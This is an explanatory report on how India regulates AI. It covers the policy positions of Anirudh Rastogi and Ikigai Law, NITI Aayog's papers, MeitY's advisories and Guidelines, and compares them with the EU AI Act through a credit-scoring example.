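# Anirudh Rastogi on how India should regulate AI

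## Who is Anirudh Rastogi, and how has India governed AI?

Anirudh Rastogi is an Indian technology lawyer and the founder and managing partner of Ikigai Law. The firm advises technology companies and takes part in debates about the rules that govern them, including how India should regulate AI. Until the end of 2025, India relied mostly on principles, voluntary guidance and its existing laws and regulators, while the European Union passed a dedicated statute, the EU AI Act, in 2024. India's approach is often called light-touch, meaning that it works mainly through voluntary commitments, guidance and existing law, with few new binding duties. It is also called sector-led, meaning that it leaves AI to each industry's regulator, such as the central bank for lending.

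### Rastogi and Ikigai Law

Rastogi launched Ikigai Law under its present name in September 2018, while he was managing partner of TRA Law. Its launch announcement, *TRA Managing Partner Rastogi Rebrands Tech Law and Policy Practice to 'Ikigai'* (2018), described a team of 14 lawyers that had worked with the food-delivery company Swiggy and helped set up the cryptocurrency exchange Koinex. The firm was then representing four cryptocurrency exchanges in the Supreme Court against the central bank's ban on banking services for their industry. The court overturned the ban in 2020, according to the firm's directory entry at Law.asia. The entry lists 36 professionals and a founding date of 2012, presumably counting the years as TRA Law. Start-ups have remained a large part of the business, and Chambers, a guide that ranks lawyers, notes Rastogi's close focus on "innovative and potentially disruptive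 enterprises".

Policy work has been part of the firm from the start. In the 2018 announcement, Rastogi described public policy as "one part law and two part communication", and Nehaa Chaudhari, who had led the policy team at TRA, was then gathering industry opinion on India's draft data protection bill. The firm tells clients what new rules would mean for them and helps them form positions and present them to government. On AI, it advised the investment firm Peak XV Partners on how regulation across South East Asia would affect its investments. It also won an Australian government grant, jointly with two universities, for a project on inclusive design in AI health technology, according to Legal 500's *Ikigai Law*. The client list that the firm supplied to Chambers includes companies that AI rules would bind, among them Microsoft and the payments company Razorpay. It also includes the Ministry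 of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy and writes those rules. The list has no dates or description of the work.

### NITI Aayog's Responsible AI papers

NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, produced the first detailed plans for governing AI in India. In its national AI strategy of June 2018, it urged rapid adoption and called for guidelines on responsible use. It then developed the guidelines over about a year, in two discussion drafts and two final papers.

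The first draft, NITI Aayog's *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), went to an expert consultation in July 2020. Its legal review found that existing law covered most of the harms AI might cause but would have to adapt. India had a Consumer Protection Act, for example, but no framework for assigning responsibility for harm caused by an AI system, whose behaviour reflects the decisions of many people at different stages. NITI Aayog also expected some sectors to need their own rules. A public authority that used AI to make administrative decisions, for instance, would have to be able to explain how it had reached them.

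The second draft, NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, was open for comment until 15 January 2021. It started from the premise that the danger of an AI system depends on where it is used. Face recognition can unlock a phone or serve surveillance, and an error in credit scoring causes different harm from an error in a self-driving car. NITI Aayog therefore proposed a "flexible risk-based approach", in which duties increase with the likely harm. Most private companies would begin with voluntary self-regulation, partly because private investment in AI lagged in India and the local risks were not yet well understood. Where a use could cause significant harm to individuals, the government could make compliance mandatory and check it through the company's own declaration or an independent audit, depending on the level of risk. Public bodies buying AI could have an ethics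 committee review the system and recommend whether to approve it.

The same draft proposed an oversight body called the Council for Ethics and Technology. The council would advise existing regulators on rules rather than enforce them itself, because NITI Aayog thought those regulators were best placed to do so. It would also keep the principles up to date, commission research, help set standards, and stop regulators in different sectors from issuing inconsistent policies.

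The principles themselves became final in February 2021, with NITI Aayog's *Principles for Responsible AI* (2021). There are seven:

- safety and reliability
- equality
- inclusivity and non-discrimination
- privacy and security
- transparency
- accountability
- the protection and reinforcement of positive human values

NITI Aayog drew them from the Constitution, particularly the Supreme Court's doctrine of constitutional morality, under which constitutional values override prevailing social attitudes. The paper covers only "narrow AI", meaning systems that solve specific problems, not artificial general intelligence.

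*Operationalizing Principles for Responsible AI* (Satish and Syal, 2021), the second final paper, came out in August 2021 and covered how to put the principles into practice. It kept the risk-based approach and filled in its steps. If a system could violate fundamental rights, or was highly likely to cause harm, the government should consider closer scrutiny and make responsible practices compulsory. For low-risk uses, it should keep the regulatory burden small and let companies regulate themselves, perhaps with ways for people to complain and get redress. Where a use's risks were still unknown, regulators could try it out in a sandbox, a controlled trial that lets them watch the effects before deciding on rules.

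Satish and Syal proposed leaving existing regulators in charge of AI in their own fields "for the time being", which would avoid conflicting guidelines and hold down the cost of compliance. Some regulators had already acted, including the securities regulator, which had issued a circular requiring reports on AI systems. But Satish and Syal thought new laws might become necessary as uses in regulated or high-risk areas matured. They gave the example of predictive policing, where the evidence law's provisions on electronic records did not cover the growing use of biometrics and algorithms. Closing that gap might take an amendment or a special statute.

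Satish and Syal's version of the Council for Ethics and Technology remained advisory and would cover all digital technology. Its members would come from fields including computer science, law, industry, civil society, the social sciences and national security. The Council could help regulators and ministries draft legislation when needed. They wanted it to complement the sector regulators and were wary of it becoming another layer of supervision.

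### The IndiaAI Mission

The government's largest commitment to AI in these years was the IndiaAI Mission, a spending programme that the Cabinet approved on 7 March 2024. Its outlay is 10,371.92 crore rupees over five years (a crore is ten million, so about 104 billion rupees). PMINDIA's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem* describes the mission's purpose as giving Indian start-ups and researchers cheaper access to computing power, better data, trained staff and capital, and building AI models within the country. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to Parliament by the junior minister Jitin Prasada, shows how the money is split between the mission's components.

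| Component | Allocation (crore rupees) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (10,000 or more graphics processors) | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre (Indian AI models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills and university places | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications for public problems | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
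| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The Mission's link to governance is the Safe and Trusted AI component, in the last row. It funds technical tools, checklists developers can use to assess their own systems, and "other guidelines and governance frameworks". It receives about a fifth as much money as overheads. By December 2024 the Mission had selected eight projects for this component. The Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur was to work on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. A team in Raipur was to work on bias in health care systems, and Civic Data Labs on an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms.

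### The March 2024 advisories

On 1 March 2024, six days before the Cabinet approved the Mission, MeitY issued an advisory that alarmed many of the companies the Mission was meant to help. It was addressed to platforms and to intermediaries, the term in Indian law for services that carry or host other people's content, such as social networks. A general election was weeks away and the government was worried about deepfakes, the subject of an earlier advisory in December 2023.

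Companies now had to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users on the Indian internet, according to LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. They also had to warn users that the output might be wrong, label AI-generated material that could serve as misinformation, and report to the ministry within 15 days on the steps they had taken. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the confusion that followed. The minister of state, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on X that the advisory applied only to large platforms and not to start-ups, but the advisory contained no exemption for start-ups. MeitY also had not defined "untested" or "Indian Internet". Critics warned that requiring permission would stifle companies building AI systems.

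On 15 March, MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and the status report. A company could release an unreliable or under-tested model as long as it told users the output might be unreliable.

The replacement was stricter in other respects. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, shows that the duties now applied to all intermediaries and platforms, whereas the earlier text and the minister's clarification had suggested they applied to large ones. Companies had to guard against content that was unlawful under any Indian law, a wider class than before. Labels on synthetic content had to make it possible to identify anyone who altered it, as well as its original creator. The replacement also restated that companies and users could face criminal penalties for breaking the underlying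 information technology law.

The advisories' legal force is doubtful. IAPP notes that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, and JSA could not identify the legal provision under which MeitY had issued them. The firm also found the replacement advisory hard to comply with, because it still gave no measure of "unreliable" and MeitY had not explained which forms of labelling it would accept. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, saw the quick reversal more favourably, as a sign of the government's agility. Binding duties to label synthetic content came in February 2026 through amendments to the information technology rules, which the law firm MoFo lists among India's AI laws.

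### From the January 2025 draft to the Guidelines

A slower process ran alongside the advisories. On 9 November 2023, MeitY had set up a subcommittee to look for gaps in the law and recommend a framework for AI. It worked under an advisory group, as part of a larger effort led by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. A year later, India had still not settled whether it needed new AI regulations or what they should look like. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) examined the views of government, industry and civil society on both questions in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie India.

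The subcommittee's draft report came out on 6 January 2025, and MeitY invited public comment. According to Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, the draft's main recommendation was a "whole-of-government approach", in which ministries and regulators would coordinate their work on AI. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, welcomed the report in its submission.

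MeitY appointed a new drafting committee in July 2025 and published the final text, MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), on 5 November. The Guidelines are not binding. They rest on seven principles, called "sutras", which Mondaq's *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines With Deliberate Focus On Enabling Innovation* lists:

- trust
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
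- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

The committee's list has as many sutras as NITI Aayog's 2021 list has principles. The committee developed them from a report on AI in finance by the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, whereas NITI Aayog had worked from the Constitution. Several ideas from the earlier list reappear under new names, such as transparency, which became "understandable by design". "Innovation over restraint" has no counterpart in the earlier list. Privacy, which shared a heading with security in 2021, is no longer named in any heading.

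MeitY recommended three national bodies, whereas NITI Aayog had proposed a single council. PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an explainer from the government's press office, lists them as an AI Governance Group, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee, and an AI Safety Institute. Several countries have set up safety institutes, which research and test AI systems but usually cannot enforce rules. An action plan sets out how the government is to carry out the framework, with short-, medium- and long-term timelines.

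Existing authorities remain responsible for enforcement. The drafting committee chose to work through current statutes and sector regulators rather than propose "a new, all-encompassing AI law", as JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025) puts it. At the launch, the government said its strategy was to consult widely and strengthen existing laws. Six weeks later, on 19 December 2025, it told Parliament that India needed no cross-sector AI law at that stage, but it moved towards one in 2026.

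## What have Rastogi and Ikigai Law said about regulating AI?

Anirudh Rastogi does not appear to have made any dated public statement on how India should regulate AI, or on NITI Aayog's papers, the IndiaAI Mission, the India AI Governance Guidelines or the EU AI Act. Ikigai Law has published a lot on AI policy since 2024, but much of it reports what guests said at its own events. Those guests mostly wanted light regulation, though they also asked for clearer standards and for officials who understand AI well enough to buy and oversee it.

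### Rastogi's own statements

The most likely places to find Rastogi's views have little on AI. Rastogi was a guest on a podcast, the One Take Show. The undated episode description covers a career in new technologies, including work for cryptocurrency exchanges and on a contract to launch a lunar lander, and quotes the Economic Times calling Rastogi a "pioneer" in pushing through India's drone regulations. It does not mention AI, though the subject may have come up in the conversation. ORF's *Anirudh Rastogi*, a contributor page at an Indian think tank, lists sustainability as the subject Rastogi often writes and speaks about.

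Rastogi's earlier work also gives no clear sign of support for or opposition to a standalone AI law, meaning a single statute for AI that applies across industries. The firm fought a central bank ban in the cryptocurrency case, but Rastogi helped create rules for drones.

Rastogi's colleagues seem to do most of the firm's public speaking on AI. The firm's monthly newsletter, TechTicker, lists its lawyers' press appearances. Ikigai Law's *Tech Ticker Issue 71* (2025) lists Aman Taneja's comments to the Economic Times on draft rules for labelling AI-generated content, and an article by Nehaa Chaudhari in the same paper on deepfakes as a problem for company boards. *TechTicker Issue 73* (Menon, 2026) lists an opinion piece by Pranav Mody and Chikita Shukla on the competition regulator's study of AI. Rastogi appears in both issues only for professional rankings, but two issues are a small sample,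 and he may well have spoken about AI elsewhere.

### What start-ups and investors wanted in March 2024

The firm's fullest record of opinion on AI rules comes from a roundtable it held in Bengaluru on 5 March 2024, four days after MeitY told companies to get government permission before releasing under-tested AI models. The 20 guests included start-up founders and heads of AI, venture capital investors, company lawyers and policy advisers. Ikigai Law published *A Roundtable On AI* (2024) on 27 May, and the full text is on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. The article attributes opinions to "some speakers" or to a group such as the investors, never to a named person.

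Everyone in the room agreed that the advisory was a "knee-jerk response". Lawyers complained that it was ambiguous and that ministers' later clarifications did not help. Unicorns (start-ups worth at least a billion dollars) did not know whether the minister's exemption for start-ups covered them, because they could technically count as large platforms. Some guests also questioned the advisory's legal basis and asked what would happen to a company that ignored it.

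These were mostly complaints about one badly drafted notice. Someone could agree with all of them and still want Parliament to pass a careful AI law, which would at least have a clear legal basis.

Ikigai Law added that MeitY soon revised the advisory "to exempt startups among other things". That is doubtful, because JSA found that the revised version covered all intermediaries and platforms. The revision removed the permission requirement for everyone, including start-ups.

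The guests proposed grading duties by risk and harm, much as NITI Aayog had suggested. Some said prescriptive rules were hard on smaller companies, and founders described having to meet obligations even when their products were unlikely to hurt anyone. Their example was the data protection officer required under India's 2023 data protection law, a post they called a huge cost centre. This was an expected cost, since the law's main duties were not yet in force. Ikigai Law's *The DPDP Rules Have Landed* (2025), a later issue of the newsletter, gives May 2027 as the date most of them will apply.

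Speakers also argued that harms from AI are easier to identify and classify than harms from the misuse of personal data. A graded system depends on this, because somebody has to assign each use to a grade. Other speakers at the same event wanted India to wait and see how AI developed while the government became better able to assess harms. If officials still have to learn how to do that, grading the harms may be harder than the first group supposed.

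Rules that set duties according to risk are not necessarily light-touch. The EU AI Act also takes this approach, and its duties for high-risk uses are binding. The roundtable participants do not seem to have settled which duties, if any, should be compulsory for the riskiest systems in India.

Investors came closest to asking for regulation outright. They said "baseline certainty" from appropriate rules gave them confidence. Venture investors are used to risk, but a known legal position works as a safety net and lets them look for opportunities more freely. They too opposed a prescriptive approach. Their request is compatible with a short statute or with existing law that regulators apply predictably. It is less compatible with government by advisory, where the rules can change within two weeks.

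Some guests preferred to start from a global framework for responsible AI. There was some consensus that countries had to identify shared ethical principles before they could harmonise laws across sectors and borders. Speakers expected this to take time and warned that hurried policymaking could produce fragmented, "hyperlocal" rules. They also wanted any framework adapted to India.

Ikigai Law said the event aimed to gauge the start-up world's "wish-list for AI regulation", so the results are best read as that world's preferences. In describing the guests, the firm mentioned no consumer groups or people who had been subject to an AI system's decision.

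### Who should set standards and test systems?

The same guests agreed less on what should come between broad principles and detailed law. Some wanted objective standards in addition to principles, and some wanted certifications with specific compliance checklists. These checklists would be rules of a kind, because a company can fail a checklist more clearly than it can fail a principle such as fairness. The approach would still be light-touch as long as certification is voluntary.

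Participants disagreed about who should write the standards. One idea was a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that would devise safety parameters and share them with the government. Supporters thought it could increase trust in AI. Others doubted that it would do much for industry or government and pointed to the competing interests it would have to manage.

One speaker suggested copying IN-SPACe, the autonomous agency under India's Department of Space that both regulates and promotes private space companies. Members of an AI equivalent would come from industry and serve limited terms. This might stop one company from dominating, but the agency would still promote the companies it regulates and draw its members from them.

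A later Ikigai Law roundtable considered the design of a public body instead, the AI Safety Institute that MeitY had begun consulting on in October 2024. More than 20 people took part, a broader group than in Bengaluru, with guests from government, embassies, universities and civil society as well as industry. Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports a consensus that the institute should have no regulatory powers, unlike the EU's AI Office, which has powers under the EU AI Act. It would research ways to evaluate AI systems, advise on how to design tests, promote voluntary standards and support existing regulators. Some participants also wanted it to run sandboxes.

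Participants looked to other countries for parts of the design. Some admired the scientific testing at NIST, the US standards agency. They also discussed the UK institute's access to technical resources and its detailed reporting, and Singapore's focus on specific harms in specific sectors. They did not want India to copy any of these approaches in full. Tests would have to work across many languages and with limited data, computing power and trained staff, and some participants warned against using Western ideas of safety without adapting them. Several favoured a central office with regional hubs, which could draw on specialists in fields such as farming and health care.

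The participants wanted testing to continue after a system's release, because both the system and its surroundings change. One compared this to reviewing a new employee's work over time. This fits poorly with the consensus against regulatory powers, because an institute that relies on voluntary standards cannot make a company submit a system for testing or withdraw one that fails. Sector regulators might do so where they have the power, but many uses of AI fall outside any regulated sector. The participants proposed a clear division of roles, with the institute as a trusted adviser, but they do not seem to have said who would act if a company refused its advice.

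### Public capacity and gaps in the law

By 2026 the firm's work had moved towards what the government itself should be able to do. In February, with support from Meta, it launched the study *Inclusive by Design: India's AI4ALL Playbook* at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The study drew on discussions in Delhi, Bengaluru and Mumbai with founders, investors, policymakers, communities and organisations that deploy AI. Ikigai Law's *Launching Inclusive By Design* (2026) presents the findings separately from the remarks of a panel at the launch.

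In its own findings, the firm starts from the point that releasing an AI system does not make it useful to everyone. Its main example is language. It argues that models trained in English cannot serve India's population by default, so developers should design for many languages and for speech from the start instead of adding translation later. One tool it studied, Dhenu.ai, gives smallholder farmers spoken advice in local languages, which helps people who cannot read. Another, Shishu Maapan, measures newborns with a smartphone and works offline.

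The firm found that the obstacles were often institutional. Government purchasing moves too slowly for AI, and datasets do not reflect the people the systems are meant to serve. People consulted for the study said that officials also needed the technical skill to judge a model's limits and the quality of its data. Without it, they said, even well-designed tools would not get past the pilot stage. The firm described AIKosh, the IndiaAI Mission's datasets platform, as a step in the right direction that still needed significant investment.

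The panellists, who included a Rwandan official and a hardware director from Meta, made similar points from experience. They said that governments had designed their purchasing procedures for roads and other infrastructure, and that the most successful AI projects had avoided those procedures by developing tools jointly with public institutions. They also praised Rwanda for involving regulators early and allowing controlled experiments within public services.

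The firm's demands fall mostly on the state, which would have to spend more on data and train its staff. It also wants developers to design for many languages, but it presents this as good design and good business and does not propose a law requiring it. Supporters of light-touch regulation could accept all of these demands, and so could supporters of a standalone AI law, since a regulator that cannot evaluate a model will struggle to enforce any statute.

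A separate project examined the law in more detail. From 2024 to 2026, Ikigai Law was the implementing partner for UNESCO's assessment of India's readiness for AI. The assessment used a long questionnaire on legal, social and other conditions, according to The Mainstream's *India Undergoes AI Readiness Review Using UNESCO's Global Framework*, and more than 600 people took part in consultations. The last consultation, in New Delhi on 3 June 2025, drew over 200 experts, according to PIB's *UNESCO and MeitY Host the 5th Stakeholder Consultation on AI Readiness Assessment* (2025).

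According to UNESCO's summary (2026), the resulting report recommended a comprehensive review of risks and laws, guidelines to help developers and deployers apply ethical principles, and closer coordination between the central and state governments. TelecomLive's *UNESCO flags inclusion, governance gaps in India's AI readiness* reports that the people consulted supported the government's reliance on principles but wanted a clearer review of regulatory gaps. This is the strongest request for more regulation in any project with the firm's name on it, but it is only a request to look for gaps before legislating. The recommendations are UNESCO's and not necessarily the firm's own policy, although the firm helped run the project.

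### Clients and funders

Ikigai Law has commercial ties to several sides of the debate. Besides Microsoft and MeitY, the client list on its Chambers page includes UNESCO and the state governments of Andhra Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. The firm also represents investors and company founders in venture capital deals, according to Chambers' *Firm Profile*. Investors and founders were among those who attended the March 2024 roundtable.

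Meta supported the Playbook, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the UNESCO assessment. On 6 November 2025, the day after MeitY published the Guidelines, the firm held a forum on AI with the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Adobe and IBM. Two senior MeitY officials, S. Krishnan and Abhishek Singh, gave the keynotes. The firm did not name a sponsor in its accounts of its two roundtables.

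### The firm's own commentary

TechTicker is the nearest thing to a regular statement of the firm's views, though it is chatty and explains policies more than it judges them. Its November 2025 issue called the Guidelines "innovation-first" and summarised MeitY's position as "build fast, mitigate sensibly", with new rules only where they are really necessary. The issue was friendly in tone and did not criticise the Guidelines, but Ikigai Law did not say that it agreed with them. It also highlighted the review of existing law that MeitY had called for, which could lead to amendments on copyright, tracing where content came from, and platforms' liability for what generative models produce.

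The same issue covered the European Commission's proposal to delay the EU AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. The firm called the proposal a "strategic recalibration" in response to competition from the United States and Asia, and told companies they could expect more time and flexibility. It also reported that civil rights groups objected to the proposal as a massive rollback of digital rights. The firm did not say in this issue whether it thinks the EU was right to pass the Act.

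The newsletter has been fairly even-handed on binding rules. When MeitY proposed in October 2025 that labels should cover at least a tenth of the picture in AI-generated videos, Ikigai Law joked that a mock-up of a living room might need one. It reported complaints that the definition of synthetic content was too vague, without endorsing them. In the same issue it described two new Californian laws, one on the safety of powerful models and one on companion chatbots, as a "pivotal moment" and raised no objection to the burden on companies. In January 2026 Menon reported on a backbench MP's bill to create a statutory AI ethics committee and fines of up to 50 million rupees, and took no side.

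The clearest example of the newsletter treating heavy regulation sympathetically is its coverage of copyright. In December 2025 India's industry department proposed letting developers train AI on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, in exchange for a share of their worldwide revenue. Copyright owners could not opt out, and the scheme would also cover systems that developers had already trained. The technology industry association NASSCOM called it a "tax on innovation". BSA, the firm's partner at the November forum, also wanted a broad exception for text and data mining. Menon acknowledged "real concerns" but credited the government with one of the first serious attempts anywhere to explain how AI training and copyright could coexist.

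All of these comments predate 11 June 2026, when the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, indicated that India might govern AI differently from its earlier stated approach (Nadkarni, 2026, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*).

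## Should India rely on existing law, or pass an AI law as the EU did?

India probably needs some binding law on AI, because its existing rules leave gaps that no sector regulator covers. The case for copying the whole EU AI Act is weaker, because the EU has postponed the Act's most demanding duties and returned some of the regulation to sector law.

India and the EU both say they regulate AI by risk. The Indian government described its Guidelines as risk-based when it told Parliament in December 2025 that it saw no need yet for a cross-sector law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The main difference is that the EU sets binding duties in advance and fines companies that break them, while India relies on voluntary measures, backed by laws it mostly passed for other purposes.

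Indian lawyers disagree about whether India should pass an AI law. Pavan Duggal, a Supreme Court advocate who specialises in technology, wants a dedicated one. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, opposes an EU-style law, partly because he thinks it is too early for one.

### How the EU AI Act works

The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, which the European Commission sets out in its overview. Most AI systems used in the EU, such as spam filters, fall into the lowest level and face no new rules.

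The top tier of the EU's law bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent. A supplier breaks it by releasing a system intended for that purpose, or one that can foreseeably produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards.

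High-risk uses are legal but will carry the heaviest duties. They include sorting job applications, marking exams, examining visa applications and scoring people for credit. The third level covers transparency. Companies must make clear that their chatbots are machines, label deepfakes and make other AI-generated content identifiable.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and form the basis of other products. Their developers must meet transparency and copyright requirements. If a model is so capable or widely used that it could cause systemic harm, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules and can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. National authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules.

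In July 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The technical standards that companies needed were late, and so were many of the national bodies meant to supervise those companies. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Part of the Act | Start date | In force in December 2026? |
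|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from August 2026) | Yes |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Ban on AI-generated sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2028 | No |

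Suppliers of generative systems on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to make their output identifiable. The duties for high-risk systems, which matter most in any comparison with India, will not apply for another year.

### A credit-scoring tool under both systems

Suppose a start-up sells a bank software that predicts whether people will repay a loan, and the bank uses it to turn down someone it should have accepted.

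In the EU the tool would normally be legal, though the AI Act treats ordinary credit scoring as a high-risk use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that credit scoring does not count as banned social scoring if the lender uses relevant financial data for a clearly defined purpose. A tool that relied on unrelated information about people's social lives might fall under the ban.

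From December 2027, the start-up will have to assess and reduce risks, check the quality of its data, keep logs, write detailed documentation and design the tool so that people can oversee it, all before launch. AFME, a trade body for Europe's financial markets, notes in its summary of the rules that the start-up also needs a quality management system and a conformity assessment, which is a check that the product meets the Act's requirements. The start-up can do this check itself. Among the sensitive uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors.

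If the start-up launched in December 2026, it would face almost none of this. It would have to take steps to improve its staff's understanding of AI, but the high-risk duties would not yet apply. It might avoid them for longer, because under the European Union's July amendments, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a tool for private banks has no such deadline. Lenders need to update credit models as the economy changes, so it will matter a lot how much retraining counts as a significant change.

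In India the start-up has no comparable checklist, because the Guidelines are not binding. Its obligations come mainly through its customer, the lender. The Reserve Bank of India supervises the lender and, under its digital lending rules, holds it responsible for the firms that handle outsourced parts of the process. Lenders must vet those firms and assess borrowers' creditworthiness in a way that auditors can check. The start-up will therefore probably face some of the same data and documentation requirements as in Europe, but in contracts whose terms vary from bank to bank.

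Both approaches rely on a sector regulator to supervise AI in banking. Under the EU AI Act, the national financial supervisor will normally oversee the high-risk systems that banks use. That supervisor will be able to act directly against the start-up, whereas the Reserve Bank's main power is over the lender. Fines for breaking the Act's high-risk duties can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the lower figure applies to small companies.

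On paper, the rejected borrower gains most from the European approach. Article 86 of the Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. The bank, as the organisation using the system, must provide the explanation. The right starts in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those do not apply until December 2027, so borrowers probably cannot rely on it yet. The exemption for older systems may also limit it after that. In the meantime, EU data protection law gives people some rights to contest fully automated decisions.

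Indian borrowers also have some protection. The Reserve Bank's fair practices code requires banks to give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing. A borrower can complain to the bank and then to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman, but the ombudsman does not review a lender's commercial judgement, which usually includes the decision to refuse a loan. India's data protection law will add a right to correct inaccurate personal data once its main duties apply in May 2027, but not a right to have an automated decision explained. A bank could truthfully give "low credit score" as its reason and still leave the borrower unable to tell whether the software made a mistake.

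### What binding rules cost small firms

Indian start-ups cite cost more often than any other argument. Founders raised it at Ikigai Law's 2024 roundtable, and Satish and Syal gave it as one of their reasons for keeping existing regulators in charge.

The EU's experience supports them. In its July amendments, it acknowledged that compliance had been more burdensome than expected, and warned that keeping the original date for the duties for high-risk AI systems could significantly increase costs. It also softened the duty to train staff about AI, partly because it burdened smaller companies.

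The EU kept the duties but made them cheaper for small firms to meet. Small and medium-sized companies can use a shorter documentation form and a simplified quality management system, and they get priority access to the AI Office's planned sandbox. The amendments extended several of these concessions to somewhat larger companies. India could offer similar relief in its own law, so the cost argument is stronger against the EU's original rules than against binding rules in general. The argument is also weaker for Indian companies that sell in Europe, since they will have to meet the EU's duties anyway.

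Critics of the voluntary approach object that it has no penalties. An Indian official quoted in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) said AI companies "must be held accountable and comply with domestic laws". The objection is much weaker for lending, where the Reserve Bank can penalise a bank that breaks its rules, than for companies that no regulator has authority over. Such a company can save money by skipping the testing that a careful competitor pays for, and it loses nothing unless a customer or court catches it.

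### Can sector regulators cover everything?

NITI Aayog and later participants in this debate made a reasonable case for having sector regulators oversee AI. The Reserve Bank already understands lending, which a new AI authority would have to learn. Existing regulators have the same advantage in medical devices and insurance.

A general law would not solve this problem by itself. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and two years later it postponed the high-risk duties, partly because national authorities had been set up late. India has fewer specialists to spare, as participants in Ikigai Law's discussions of the AI Safety Institute recognised.

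The EU has also moved towards sector rules for some products. In July, it decided to replace most of the AI Act's direct requirements for AI in machinery with requirements under its machinery law. For several other products, the Commission can now limit particular duties if sector law already gives equal or better protection. In both cases, however, the Act sets a minimum. The machinery rules must reflect its requirements on risk and data by August 2028. India's regulators have no such minimum to apply.

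The EU treats software that sorts job applications as high-risk, but India has no regulator that oversees private recruitment as the Reserve Bank oversees banks. A rejected applicant in India would have to base a complaint on general law, probably without knowing that software had made the choice. Predictive policing, Satish and Syal's example, has a similar gap.

Existing laws, such as those against discrimination, also offer weaker redress when people cannot find out what happened. The European Commission justifies the Act on the ground that people often cannot learn why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to show that it treated them unfairly. India could fix much of this with a short statute that required companies to keep records and explain important decisions, and left enforcement to existing regulators where there are any.

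### Speed and certainty

Supporters of existing law also say it is easier to change, and India's record supports this. In March 2024, MeitY withdrew its permission requirement for AI models two weeks after issuing it. It adopted rules on labelling synthetic content about four months after proposing them in October 2025. The EU's amendments to its AI law, then only two years old, took eight months from proposal to entry into force.

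Still, the EU added a ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs, after such tools had spread widely. Lawmakers can keep a statute up to date with the technology if they are willing to amend it.

Regulating quickly can hurt companies, however. The 2024 advisories left companies doubting their scope and legality, as IAPP reported, when investors were asking for certainty. A law passed by Parliament would at least settle who has the power to make the rules. It can also allow companies to do things they might otherwise avoid. Under strict conditions, the EU now lets AI developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. A credit-scoring company could use such data to check whether its tool disadvantages a minority.

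But the EU has not provided much certainty lately. Its amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money early, and those that had waited benefited. India could easily end up with the same problem if it passes a detailed law before it has standards and trained staff. Narendran's "for now" seems right on this point, though it supports phasing duties in rather than having none.

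### The government's change of position in 2026

In February 2026 the Indian government tightened its existing information technology rules, requiring platforms such as X and Instagram to remove AI-generated content within three hours if a court or competent authority flags it. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports that the amendments also defined synthetic content for the first time. The definition covers AI-made or altered material that looks or sounds real, and excludes routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work. The government later proposed that labels on synthetic video stay visible throughout.

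These duties are binding, so they are hard to call light-touch. But they needed no new statute, and in that sense they support the view that India can respond to AI through its existing laws.

By April, officials expected the new Artificial Intelligence Governance and Economic Group to push for a unified legal framework. The group is apparently the government's version of the coordinating body in the Guidelines. According to Aryan, the framework would cover every company offering AI services in India, including the developers of language models and chatbots, and would include sandboxes.

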